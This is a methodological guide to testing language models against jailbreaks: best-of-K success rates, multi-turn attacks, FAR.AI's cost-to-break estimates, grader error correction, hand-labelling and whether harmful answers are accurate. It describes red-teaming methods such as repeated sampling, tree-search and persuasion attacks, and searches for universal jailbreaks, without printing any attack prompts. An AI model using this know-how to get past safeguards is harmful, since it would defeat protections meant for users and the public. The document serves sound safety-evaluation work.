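One harmful answer is enough to show that a model can produce it, as long as the tester saves the full transcript. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends archiving raw outputs because repeating a request may not produce the same answer.

The transcript matters most when the developer can't reproduce the failure. If a prompt gets a harmful answer 2% of the time, a developer who tries it 50 times has a 36% chance of seeing only harmless answers. Fifty harmless answers would be evidence that the failure is uncommon, but they wouldn't show that the tester's answer was fake.

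## Setting how hard the tester tries

Most models will eventually give a harmful answer to a tester who keeps trying. An attack success rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the number of attempts, the length of the conversations, and the hours and money the tester spent. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, the same model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests and on up to 99.4% under attack.

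### How repeated attempts add up

If one answer to a request is harmful with probability $p$, it is harmless with probability $1-p$, and $K$ independent answers are all harmless with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance that at least one of them is harmful, the best-of-K rate, is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

For a request with a $p$ of 1%, the best-of-K rate is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 98% after 392, although the model is equally safe on every attempt.

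The relevant rate depends on the user. The one-shot rate applies to someone who asks a chatbot a question once and reads the answer. The best-of-K rate is closer to what a criminal can get by using a script to ask repeatedly, provided that the criminal can recognize a good answer among the bad ones and the developer doesn't close the account first.

Repeating requests also creates more chances for grading mistakes. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, it would report success on 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each, even against a model that never gives a harmful answer.

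### 392 attempts against one

Chouldechova and colleagues found the two rates being compared in a study of Llama 2, an old family of open models. In that study, Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival method on 31%, and concluded that theirs was more effective. For their own method, they collected eight answers to each request under each of 49 combinations of sampling settings, or 392 answers per request. A program picked the answer that looked most harmful, and the request counted as a success if the grader also judged that answer harmful. For the rival method, they refined each request over 500 steps but then collected only one answer.

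The 89% is therefore close to a best-of-392 rate, while the 31% is based on one attempt per request. This doesn't make the rival method better, and with 500 steps of refinement, it didn't obviously use less compute either. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would take 392 of the rival's 500 intermediate versions and count a request as a success if any of them worked.

They also reran the experiment to find out whether the sampling settings mattered or only the repetition. The one-shot rate hardly changed at most temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. This can happen because the same one-shot rate can arise in different ways. If a fifth of the requests always get a harmful answer and the rest never do, both rates are 20%. If every request has a 20% chance of getting a harmful answer on each try, the one-shot rate is still 20%, but the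 best-of-49 rate is practically 100%. Higher temperatures moved the models part of the way from the first case towards the second.

### Sending the request again unchanged

A jailbreak judged on its best of many attempts has to beat sending the original request just as many times. Chouldechova and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 7B Chat, using 160 requests from an earlier study by Chu and colleagues. They sampled 50 answers per request at a temperature of 2, and the grader counted at least one answer as a success for 83% of the requests. In the earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on this model, also with about 50 attempts per request, and many of the others had stayed below 60%. That study compared the jailbreaks with a baseline of 31%, which came from a single answer per request.

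The 83% is weak evidence of how dangerous the model was, since many of those 160 requests were harmless or borderline. The two studies also used different graders, so the true gap between 83% and 88% could be larger or smaller. But the result shows that a large part of a jailbreak's apparent success can come from repetition alone.

Simply repeating a clearly harmful request rarely gets the leading models of 2026 to comply. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) sent each of 360 requests about weapons and cyberattacks ten times to each of four models, with no jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 complied with none of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one each, and Grok 4.5 with 15, or about 4%. Fable 5's result mostly reflects its filters, which blocked every request before the model could answer.

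The drop from 83% to between 0% and 4% can't be attributed to progress alone, because FAR.AI chose clearly harmful requests and repeated them ten times instead of 50. Whatever the cause of the drop, a quick tester who gives an attack 50 attempts should also give the unaltered requests 50 attempts and publish both rates.

### Unequal odds in the Claude Opus 4.5 tests

The formula for the best-of-K rate applies to one request. Across a whole test, it works only if every request has the same chance of success, and real tests can be far from that. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, includes a test by the security firm Gray Swan at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Most of the attacks in it were prompt injections, which try to make an AI agent follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. The Decoder gives the success rates as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%:

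| Attempts | Measured | Same odds on every task | 7.5% chance on 63% of tasks, none on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

If attacks had a 4.7% chance of success per attempt on every task, almost all the tasks would have had a successful attack by the hundredth attempt. More than a third had none, so some tasks must be far more vulnerable than others. The last column shows one simple mixture that fits the three figures almost exactly, but three figures are too few to prove it is the right one. Some tasks could also have a chance of success so small that it would take a thousand attempts to reveal it.

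Conversely, a reader who saw only the 63% and assumed equal odds would calculate a one-shot rate of about 1%, roughly a fifth of the measured rate. Neither rate can be worked out from the other, so testers have to measure both.

Each "single attempt" in this test also used an attack that had already taken a great deal of work to develop. The attacks came from a contest in which thousands of expert red teamers refined their methods against leading models, and Gray Swan kept the attacks that had worked on several models. An amateur's first attempt would probably succeed much less often than 4.7% of the time.

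VentureBeat reported the three figures as results for coding environments. The system card's coding figures are much lower and come from a different attacker, an automated one that learns from its failures. That attacker succeeded in 0.3% or 0.7% of cases with one attempt and in 10.0% or 17.5% with 200, depending on whether the model reasoned at length first. In a table, VentureBeat also listed the 4.7% beside 89% for GPT-5, under a heading about one attempt at coding. The 89% comes from SPLX's overall score for the raw model, which isn't a rate for coding attacks.

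More attempts can't make up for too few tasks. In Anthropic's tests of computer use, extra safeguards lowered the one-attempt failure rate of the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning at length, from 14.2% to 9.1%. After 200 attempts, however, it failed in 85.7% of cases without the safeguards and 92.9% with them. Every 200-attempt figure in the results table is a multiple of one-fourteenth, which suggests that there were only 14 scenarios and that the apparent harm from the safeguards was a difference of one scenario. Opus 4.5 had a 0% failure rate after 200 attempts, which VentureBeat called "complete resistance". If that rate came from only 14 scenarios, the true share of vulnerable ones could be as high as 19%.

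### Longer conversations

Effort can also go into one long conversation instead of many short ones. In May 2026, Conley and Chang at Cisco compared 15 closed models on two kinds of test. In the single-turn test, each model got 2,006 attack prompts, one message each. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could adapt to the model's replies, in roughly 97 conversations per model. The two tests ordered the models quite differently, as these five show:

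| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok had equal rates in the single-turn test, but in the multi-turn test one had the lowest rate of all 15 models and the other the highest. A buyer who saw only the single-turn results would also have had little reason to prefer Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.4.

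The fall for Nova 2 Lite is odd, because an attacker who may send several messages can always stop after the first, so extra turns shouldn't make the same attack less successful. Most likely, the two tests differ in more than length. About 97 conversations can't cover the same range as 2,006 prompts, and Cisco deliberately included prompts that had worked before. The multi-turn rate is also calculated per attack rather than per conversation, and conversations averaged nearly five attacks each. Conley and Chang are right that a single-turn rate doesn't predict a multi-turn rate, but their figures don't show how much of the difference came from the extra turns.

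The amount of effort in a "multi-turn" test varies. According to VentureBeat, the testing company Promptfoo found that the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.2 rose from a baseline of 4.3% to 78.5% in multi-turn scenarios. Cisco's single-turn rate for GPT-5.2 was almost the same, 4.7%, but its multi-turn rate was only 23.5%. Different requests and graders may account for some of that gap, but a reader can't tell how much without knowing the number of turns and whether the attacker could start over.

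### Pricing a jailbreak

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard reports the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, not a success rate. Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They ran the same 1,000 random combinations of known techniques against every model.

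To estimate the cost, they imagine an attacker who tests the candidates one at a time on a budget. The attacker first screens each one on eight requests and drops it unless it works on at least four. Survivors go through a confirmation test on about 103 requests, the number needed to distinguish a true success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence. The attacker stops at the first candidate that passes. The expected cost is

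$$\text{cost} = \bar c \times \left[\,8 + 95\,\bar s\,\right] \times \frac{N}{\sum_v w_v} \times R$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average price of one attempt and $\bar s$ is the average chance of passing the screen, so the bracket is the expected number of attempts per candidate. $N$ is the number of candidates and $w_v$ is the chance that candidate $v$ passes both tests, so the fraction is the number of candidates the attacker expects to go through. $R$ is at least 1 and corrects for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten separate ideas.

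If each attempt cost two cents, 5% of candidates passed the screen, 1% passed both tests and there were no duplicates (all invented figures), the cost would be about $26. An attacker who skipped the screen and ran the full test on every candidate would pay about $206. In FAR.AI's own results, skipping the screen made a jailbreak five to eleven times as expensive. The ranking of models is much more reliable than the prices, because Grok 4.5 remained the cheapest to break and Gemini 3.1 Pro the second cheapest under every setting the researchers tried.

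The headline prices come from a simpler calculation, which divides the money spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Random search found 63 for Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. Both models would count as broken in a test that recorded only whether any of 1,000 attempts worked, even though each jailbreak cost nearly five times as much to find for Gemini 3.1 Pro as for Grok 4.5.

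FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, describes $58 as enough for an attack that got harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. But according to the technical report, $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one domain, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The report gives a minimum cost of about $14,200 to find a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which yielded none in any domain. Grok and Gemini have the same minimum in biology, regardless of what each company charges, so the figure reflects the size of the test more than the strength of a particular model. It also applies only to the kind of search FAR.AI ran, which left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Those attacks may find a jailbreak for less.

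The tester's skill changes the result more than any of the settings. One experienced red teamer put together another 500 candidates from the same techniques. Of these, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 (46%) for Gemini, compared with 6% and 2% in the random search. The price does not include the red teamer's time or the work of building the toolkit.

A model's "cost to break" in dollars also depends on what the developer charges per word, so a company that doubled its API prices would double that figure without improving any safeguards. A careful tester therefore publishes the number of attempts as well as the dollar cost.

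### Deciding when to stop

Many testers stop as soon as they get a harmful answer. This is enough to show that a model can give one, but it biases estimates of how often it does. If testers all stop at their first success and report one divided by the number of attempts, they will report an average of 26% when the true rate is 10%, and almost 5% when it is 1%. The average is too high because testers who succeed early report very high rates, such as 100% for a success on the first attempt and 50% for one on the second.

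The simplest remedy is to choose the number of attempts in advance and complete them all. A tester can instead stop after a preset number of harmful answers, $r$, as long as $r$ is at least two. The unbiased estimate of the rate of harmful answers is then $(r-1)/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the number of independent attempts it took. If $r$ is 5 and the fifth harmful answer comes on the 60th attempt, the estimate is 4/59, or 6.8%.

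Stopping early also makes individual attacks look more effective than they are. A candidate attack that works on 20% of requests has about a 6% chance of passing FAR.AI's eight-request screen, so about 56 of 1,000 such candidates would pass. A tester who stopped there could report any of them as a jailbreak that works at least half the time. FAR.AI's later stages would eliminate nearly all of them by testing survivors on 24 new requests and then on the full set of 72 in the domain. A tester with less time can do the same on a smaller scale by developing an attack on some of the requests and reporting its success rate only on the others.

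Unreported failed attempts can make a model seem easier to break than it is, even when every tester is honest. If 200 people each make ten independent attempts on launch day, and each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, the probability that at least one person succeeds is 86%. Anyone who succeeds can truthfully post that they broke the model's safeguards in ten attempts or fewer, while the unsuccessful testers have nothing to post.

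A good record shows which attempt at each request succeeded first, or that none did within the limit. Readers can then calculate the best-of-K rate for any K up to that limit and compare the test with others that stopped sooner, which they can't do from a single percentage. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often define their success rates ambiguously and omit the calculation from their released code. For the Llama 2 case, the researchers had to run their own experiments because the existing logs weren't detailed enough.

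### Giving every model the same effort

Two equally safe models, each with a 2% chance of failure per attempt, will fail on about 18% and 64% of requests if the tester makes ten attempts per request on the first and 50 on the second. Few testers would plan such an unequal comparison, but it is easy to make one by accident. A tester who breaks the first model in five minutes may spend the rest of the afternoon on the second because it is more interesting. Someone who develops an attack on one model and then runs it on three others has given the first far more attention, so it will probably look the weakest.

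MLCommons tests every system in its jailbreak benchmark with the same publicly known attacks and the same graders. It reports a "resilience gap", the difference between the share of acceptable answers without an attack and the share under attack. The gap can mislead unless both shares are reported with it. A system that drops from 60% acceptable answers to 40% has a smaller gap than one that drops from 99% to 69% (20 points versus 30), but it is worse both with and without an attack.

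Even FAR.AI's test didn't treat the models perfectly equally. It limited answers to 128,000 tokens for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 30,000 for Grok 4.5 and 8,192 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues disclosed the shorter limit. It may have cut off fewer than one answer in a thousand, so it can't explain the differences between the models.

A team with one day and three models could allow 20 attempts per request and two hours of manual work per model, then keep to those limits even when a model fails in the first minute. If one model seems to warrant more testing, the team can report the extra attempts separately and leave them out of the comparison.

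## Grading the answers

After a test, the tester has to decide which of hundreds or thousands of answers are failures. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that the choice of grader can matter more than the choice of requests. Yet reports of quick tests often omit which grader was used, as SPLX's did.

### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader is a text search for phrases such as "I can't help with that". It counts any answer without such a phrase as a successful attack, including refusals in unfamiliar words, which makes the model look less safe than it is. It also counts an answer as a refusal when the model apologizes and then helps anyway, which hides a successful attack.

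*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examines Garak, a popular free program that attacks a model and grades its answers. Simple rules make up 82% of Garak's graders. The researchers also had a language model, Grok 4.1, grade the same answers from three models. Garak and Grok disagreed on more than 5% of the answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. The researchers then used GPT-5.2 as a referee for the 22 categories. It agreed with Garak on 72% of verdicts and with Grok on 89%, although Garak's rules did better in four categories. Some of Grok's advantage may come from Grok and GPT-5.2 making the same mistakes.

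A trained classifier is a model that has learned from human-labelled examples to sort answers into harmful and harmless. It is fast and consistent, but it can fail on answers unlike those examples. Chouldechova and colleagues mention that the classifier in Huang's study of Llama 2 labelled some answers harmful even though they contained only a marker for an unknown word or for the end of the text.

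Many testers now have a general-purpose language model grade the answers using written instructions. A lenient grader gives credit to an answer that opens with "Sure, here is", even if nothing useful follows. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) gives an extreme example with 100 answers to requests that an attack had encoded or scrambled. According to the study's reference grader, 99 of the answers weren't refusals, but none contained the harmful information. The attack success rate was therefore 99% or 0%, depending on whether an answer has to contain anything harmful to count as a success.

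Language models used as graders can also give too much weight to a refusal. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, took harmful answers that three small language models had correctly flagged and put one sentence of polite refusal in front of each. The models then changed between 39% and 88% of their verdicts to harmless. A trained classifier changed only 0.4% of its verdicts.

A panel of language models reduces the influence of any one model's quirks, but it can't correct mistakes that most members share, and weak members can outvote a strong one. Erez and colleagues found that a majority vote of three models agreed with the referee on 88.1% of answers, slightly less than Grok did alone.

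Researchers judge the other graders against human reviewers, but human reviewers also disagree with each other. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), nine reviewers each labelled the same 40 answers. Their reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict, but only 0.54 for whether an answer legitimized the harm and 0.63 for whether it enabled it, so they apparently agreed more on whether an answer was unsafe than on why. A single reviewer then labelled each of the other 819 answers.

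### How grading errors change the rate

Two numbers describe a grader's mistakes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that it marks as harmful, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it marks as harmful. If the true failure rate is $\alpha$, the measured rate $m$ will on average be

$$m = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

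The first term is the harmful answers that the grader catches, and the second is the harmless answers that it wrongly adds. With a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 10%, which sounds like a good grader, the results are:

| True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% |
| 1% | 10.9% |
| 5% | 14.3% |
| 20% | 27.0% |
| 60% | 61.0% |
| 90% | 86.5% |

Wrongly marking harmless answers as harmful inflates the measured failure rate most for the safest models, because more of their answers are harmless. It also makes improvements look smaller than they are. If a developer cut its model's true failure rate from 5% to 1%, the measured rate would fall only from about 14% to 11%.

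Above a certain true rate, the harmful answers that the grader misses outnumber the harmless ones that it adds, and the measured rate is too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive this break-even point, which in the present notation is

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{FPR} + (1-\text{TPR})}$$

For the grader in the table, it is 67%.

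The formula treats the FPR as fixed, but it depends on the answers. Almost any grader can recognize a blunt refusal. FAR.AI measured a rate of 0.3% for Kimi K3.1 Pro without an attack, so its grader can hardly have flagged more than 0.3% of the harmless answers. Long, cooperative answers that contain nothing harmful are much harder to grade, and attacks tend to produce them. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared common graders on a set of answers without any refusals, and the best one flagged 3.9% of the harmless answers. A tester who checks a grader only on plain refusals will therefore overestimate how well it grades the answers that attacks produce.

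If the tester knows both error rates, reversing the formula gives the true rate:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{m - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

A measured rate of 14.25% becomes $(0.1425 - 0.10)/0.85$, or 5%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives this correction and notes that it assumes the TPR is higher than the FPR. If the two are equal, the grader flags harmful and harmless answers equally often, and no formula can recover the true rate. A negative corrected rate usually means that the true rate is close to zero or that the FPR estimate is too high.

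In practice, the tester has to estimate both error rates from answers that people have labelled by hand, which adds uncertainty. If the grader marks $n$ answers, and people have separately labelled $m_1$ harmful and $m_0$ harmless ones, Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\alpha) = \frac{\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n} + (1-\hat\alpha)^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + \hat\alpha^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}$$

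Suppose the grader in the table marks 500 answers, and people label 100, of which five are harmful. The corrected rate is 5%, give or take about 8 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from having only 95 harmless answers to estimate the false positive rate from, so grading thousands more answers by machine would reduce it only slightly.

### Two equally safe systems

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail on exactly half of the requests. The same grader marks both systems' answers and is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured failure rates are 46% for system A and 60% for system B.

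These figures imply that the grader's error rates differ between the two systems. It catches 76% of A's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for B. This could easily happen if, for instance, B often discusses a dangerous topic at length without giving usable details. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of responding safely, which both a rule-based grader and GPT-4 often marked as harmful. Both rarely made this error with other models.

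A tester who hand-labels only A's answers and uses the resulting error rates for both systems will make the comparison worse. A's corrected rate will correctly be 50%, but B's will be $(0.60-0.16)/0.60$, or 73%. The false gap grows from 14 to 23 percentage points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data when language models graded two other models' answers to exam questions. In biology, the difference between TPR and FPR was 0.09 or 0.18 for one model's answers, depending on the grader, and 0.38 or 0.53 for the other's. In one comparison, a correction that used the same labels for both models confidently ranked them in the wrong order. Fiedler recommends checking how well the grader does on each model's answers before trusting any correction. This matters especially on launch day, when nobody has yet checked any grader on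 the new model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also warns that language-model graders become unreliable when the attack, the target model or the data changes.

### The AI4I study of three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) describes one of the largest outside tests of recent models. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) attacked Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 through an API, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Another language model wrote most of the attacks. It revised its prompts in response to the target's answers in the "tree search" attack and reworded each request once in the "persuasion" attack.

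A fast grader scored the answers during the attack and flagged apparent successes. A panel of five leading models from different companies then graded all 6,840 flagged attempts. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of the five judged the answer harmful.

The panel rejected just over half of the apparent successes. The share it upheld ranged from 15.5% to 93.8%, depending on the model and the attack. The lowest share was for one of the adaptive attacks on Opus 4.8. The panel put that attack's success rate at 7.7%, which implies that the fast grader had flagged about 49% of attempts as successes. A quick tester with only the fast grader would have published a rate more than six times as high as the panel's.

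The 93.8% figure comes from the tree search against Fable 5.1, the only campaign in which the attacker model graded its own attacks. The other campaigns used a separate grader for the first stage, and at most 71.8% of their apparent successes survived. Part of the range is therefore due to the difference in graders.

The panel's members differed greatly in strictness. GPT-6 Astra Pro judged 66.5% of the flagged answers harmful, Qwen3.8 Max 66.0%, Grok 4.6 59.2%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 58.3%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%. Because Gemini so often voted no, an answer usually needed the votes of all four other models to be counted as harmful.

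Franco kept every vote and published the rates for each possible rule. These figures cover the two attacks that AI4I ran in full on all three models:

| Model | 1 vote needed | 2 votes | 3 votes | 4 votes | 5 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 4.13% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 9.91% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.75% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

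Fable 5 is the safest under every rule, but the order of the other two models depends on how strict the panel is. Opus 4.8 looks slightly worse than Fable 5.1 if one or two votes are enough, and three times as safe if the vote must be unanimous. Franco acknowledges this but also argues that using the same panel for every model preserves the gaps between them. The table and the example of systems A and B both contradict that argument.

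The study's first version, from June 2026, used three graders and required two votes to count an answer as a success. It reported 1,620 successes against Opus 4.8 and 702 against Fable 5, compared with 1,315 and 620 in the current version. One of the three graders confirmed 99% to 100% of the answers it graded, so in practice an answer needed only one more vote.

Another weakness in the comparison between the two Fable models is that AI4I tested Fable 5.1 some months after the others and with a newer attacker model. The higher attack success rate against Fable 5.1 may therefore partly reflect better-written attacks. Franco acknowledges this but gives reasons to think the effect is limited. One reason is that a better attacker should have raised the success rate of every attack about equally, whereas the rate for persuasion rose from 0.42% to 7.63% and the rate for tree search rose much less.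 This is not very convincing, because the persuasion attack gets only one attempt at the wording, so a better writer could matter more there. Franco also writes that the gap under tree search is zero once blank answers are excluded, but the study's table gives 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but AI4I hasn't done so.

Blank answers also affect the interpretation. Fable 5 returned nothing in 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded about equally often against both, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under this attack comes largely from declining to reply. The rate that includes blanks is the relevant one for someone deciding which product is safer, because a blank answer gives an attacker nothing to use. The rate without blanks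 indicates what might happen if an attacker got past whatever produced them, but it covers a different set of requests for each model.

Franco calls the published rates lower bounds, because the panel never saw the answers that the fast grader had missed. The rates are lower bounds only if the panel made few false positives, which nobody has checked at scale. In a small sample of unanimous verdicts, Franco found that about a fifth of the answers opened with a refusal or an educational framing and then gave the requested substance. In one example, the model declined to help with emotional abuse and then listed manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". Franco counts this as a jailbreak, but a charity for victims of abuse might publish a similar list, and a different rubric could reasonably call the answer harmless.

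### Do graders usually inflate the rate?

Franco says single graders over-report success, and many people in the field expect them to. Gao tested this on 596 answers that three people had labelled. A trained classifier published with HarmBench had a precision of 0.835, meaning that 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Its recall, the share of harmful answers it flagged, was 0.974. Three small language models also had fairly high precision, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

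By the human labels, about 45% of the answers were harmful. Gao's figures imply these rates for each grader:

| Grader | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged | Measured rate | Inflates if the true rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% | 86% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 3% | 0.6% |

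The classifier would make the result too high for almost any model, while the two Qwen models would make it too low for all but the safest. Gao didn't tune the graders' instructions, so better wording might have raised the graders' recall.

For the classifier, Gao suggests multiplying the measured rate by the precision. That works reasonably well on these 596 answers, where it gives 44%. But precision falls when harmful answers are rare. If the true rate were 5% and the classifier made errors at the same rates, the measured rate would be about 20%, and Gao's correction would lower it only to 17%. Correcting with TPR and FPR avoids this problem.

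Bin Safi found an even larger spread when eight graders used the same instructions to sort 900 answers into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. Llama 3.1 8B marked 1.0% of the answers as compliant, while gpt-oss-20b marked 24.8%. The three smallest graders tended to mark compliant answers as evasive, especially when the attack had disguised the request as fiction or history. On answers from another model, Llama marked none as compliant but still agreed with the reference grader 78% of the time, because most of the answers were refusals, which it recognized easily.

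Human annotators found more compliance than any of the eight graders. They estimated 27.1% for the first set of answers and 28.2% for the second, while the reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave 16.5% and 14.9% on the same samples. The samples were small, so the best graders may have been about right. The smallest graders' estimates were clearly far too low, and a developer could use one of these graders to make a broken safeguard appear to work.

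Bin Safi and Gao both found that small models miss harmful answers. By contrast, GPT-5.2, the grader in Erez and colleagues' study, slightly over-reported successes. Compared with one researcher's labels for 200 of the answers, it wrongly reported ten successes and missed four.

Graders therefore don't always inflate results. Inflation is likely when a lenient grader marks the answers of a fairly safe model, which is common in launch-week tests of leading models. Small language models given strict or confusing instructions tend to deflate results instead. Using better models as graders doesn't remove the problem, since the five on Franco's panel were all leading models of 2026 and still differed more than threefold. Without some human labels, a tester can't know whether a grader's results are too high or too low.

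### Hand-labelling for a small team

A team of two or three can check its grader in a day or so:

1. Write the rubric before looking at any results. Bin Safi's brief for annotators is a good model because it asks only whether the person got what they asked for. It offers six labels: gave it, gave part of it, sidestepped it, refused, nonsense and blank. The team should decide in advance which labels count as failures and what to do with difficult cases, such as advice on protecting card data in reply to a question about stealing it.
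2. For each model, divide the answers into those the grader flagged and those it didn't, and draw a random sample from each group. A purely random sample from a safe model would contain too few harmful answers to be useful.
3. Shuffle all the samples together and hide the model's name, the attack's name and the grader's verdict. Tell the annotators that the mix isn't representative. They should read each answer to the end, because an opening refusal can be misleading.
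4. Have two people label at least 40 of the same answers independently, and calculate their agreement before they discuss any differences.
5. Publish the rubric, the grader's exact name and instructions, the raw rate, the corrected rate and the counts behind them.

The two samples give the corrected rate directly. If $a$ is the share of sampled flagged answers that people judged harmful, and $b$ is the same share for unflagged answers, the estimate is

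$$\hat\alpha = m\,a + (1-m)\,b$$

Suppose the grader flags 72 of 500 answers, a raw rate of 14.4%. The team reads all 72 and finds 24 harmful ones. It also reads 100 of the 428 unflagged answers and finds none. The corrected rate is 24 out of 500, or 4.8%. By the rule of three, up to about 3% of the unflagged answers could still be harmful, which would add about 13 harmful answers and raise the rate to 7.4%. Franco's panel checked only flagged answers, so its check could lower the rate but not raise it.

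Raw agreement between two annotators can be misleading when harmful answers are rare. If each calls 5% of answers harmful at random, they will agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. In this example, 95% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.47, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Bin Safi's annotators reached kappas of 0.80 and 0.70 with six labels. If a team's kappa is much lower, its rubric probably needs clearer rules, and the annotators should rewrite it and relabel the answers.

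Changing the rubric partway through grading can shift the results. In Bin Safi's study, three decisions made after the first labelling raised the share of answers that one grader labelled as non-refusals from 42.3% to 58.7%. Its compliance rate stayed at about 22%, because nearly all the label changes were between refusal and evasion. A team that revises its rubric should apply the new version to every model and report the results from both versions.

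Bin Safi allowed annotators about 75 minutes per 100 answers, so the 172 in the example would take one person a little over two hours. A team with less time can at least count how often the grader used each label. If it marked 180 answers as evasive and none as compliant, as Llama did, someone should read a few dozen of the evasive ones before publishing. Labels collected this way show whether the model gave what the request asked for. Checking whether the information is correct or adds anything is a separate step.

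## Checking whether a harmful answer is accurate and adds anything

A grader can confirm that a model complied with a harmful request, but the answer may still be wrong. Even a correct answer may not let anyone do something they couldn't already do with a search engine or another model. Most quick tests don't check for either possibility, and many testers describe the answer as dangerous anyway.

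The share of requests on which an attacker gains something is a product of three factors:

$$\Pr(\text{gain}) = \Pr(C)\cdot\Pr(A \mid C)\cdot\Pr(N \mid A, C)$$

An attacker gains from a request only if the model complies, its answer is accurate, and the answer adds something new. If a model complies with 50% of requests, 60% of those answers are accurate, and 10% of the accurate ones add something new, an attacker gains from 3% of requests. These figures are invented, but real ones can fall as steeply. OpenAI's invited biologists reported 46 potential GPT-5 jailbreaks, and OpenAI judged only three to be of practical use for a weapon.

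The calculation suits harms that take skill to cause, such as breaking into computers or making weapons, but not every harm. A chatbot that encourages a teenager's eating disorder does damage even if other websites give the same advice, so CCDH didn't need to compare GPT-5's answers about self-harm with a search engine's.

### Fluent answers that don't work

A tester without training in chemistry can see that an answer is detailed, confident and on topic, but can't tell whether each step is correct. One wrong step can ruin a procedure without making the text look less convincing. If each of ten essential steps has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the whole procedure has a 60% chance of being correct. At 90% per step, that chance falls to 35%.

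A language model used as a grader may have the same blind spot. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around the problem by using questions with known answers. They made several models refuse questions about school mathematics or biology, attacked them with eight kinds of jailbreak, and checked the answers that came back. If $a_0$ is the original model's accuracy and $a_1$ is the accuracy of the answers obtained under attack, the "jailbreak tax" is

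$$\frac{a_0 - a_1}{a_0}$$

One attack reduced accuracy on the mathematics questions by 91%, from about 94% to about 8%. Other attacks barely reduced it. The researchers found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak got an answer and how accurate the answers were, so an attack with a success rate near 100% could still produce answers that are nearly all wrong.

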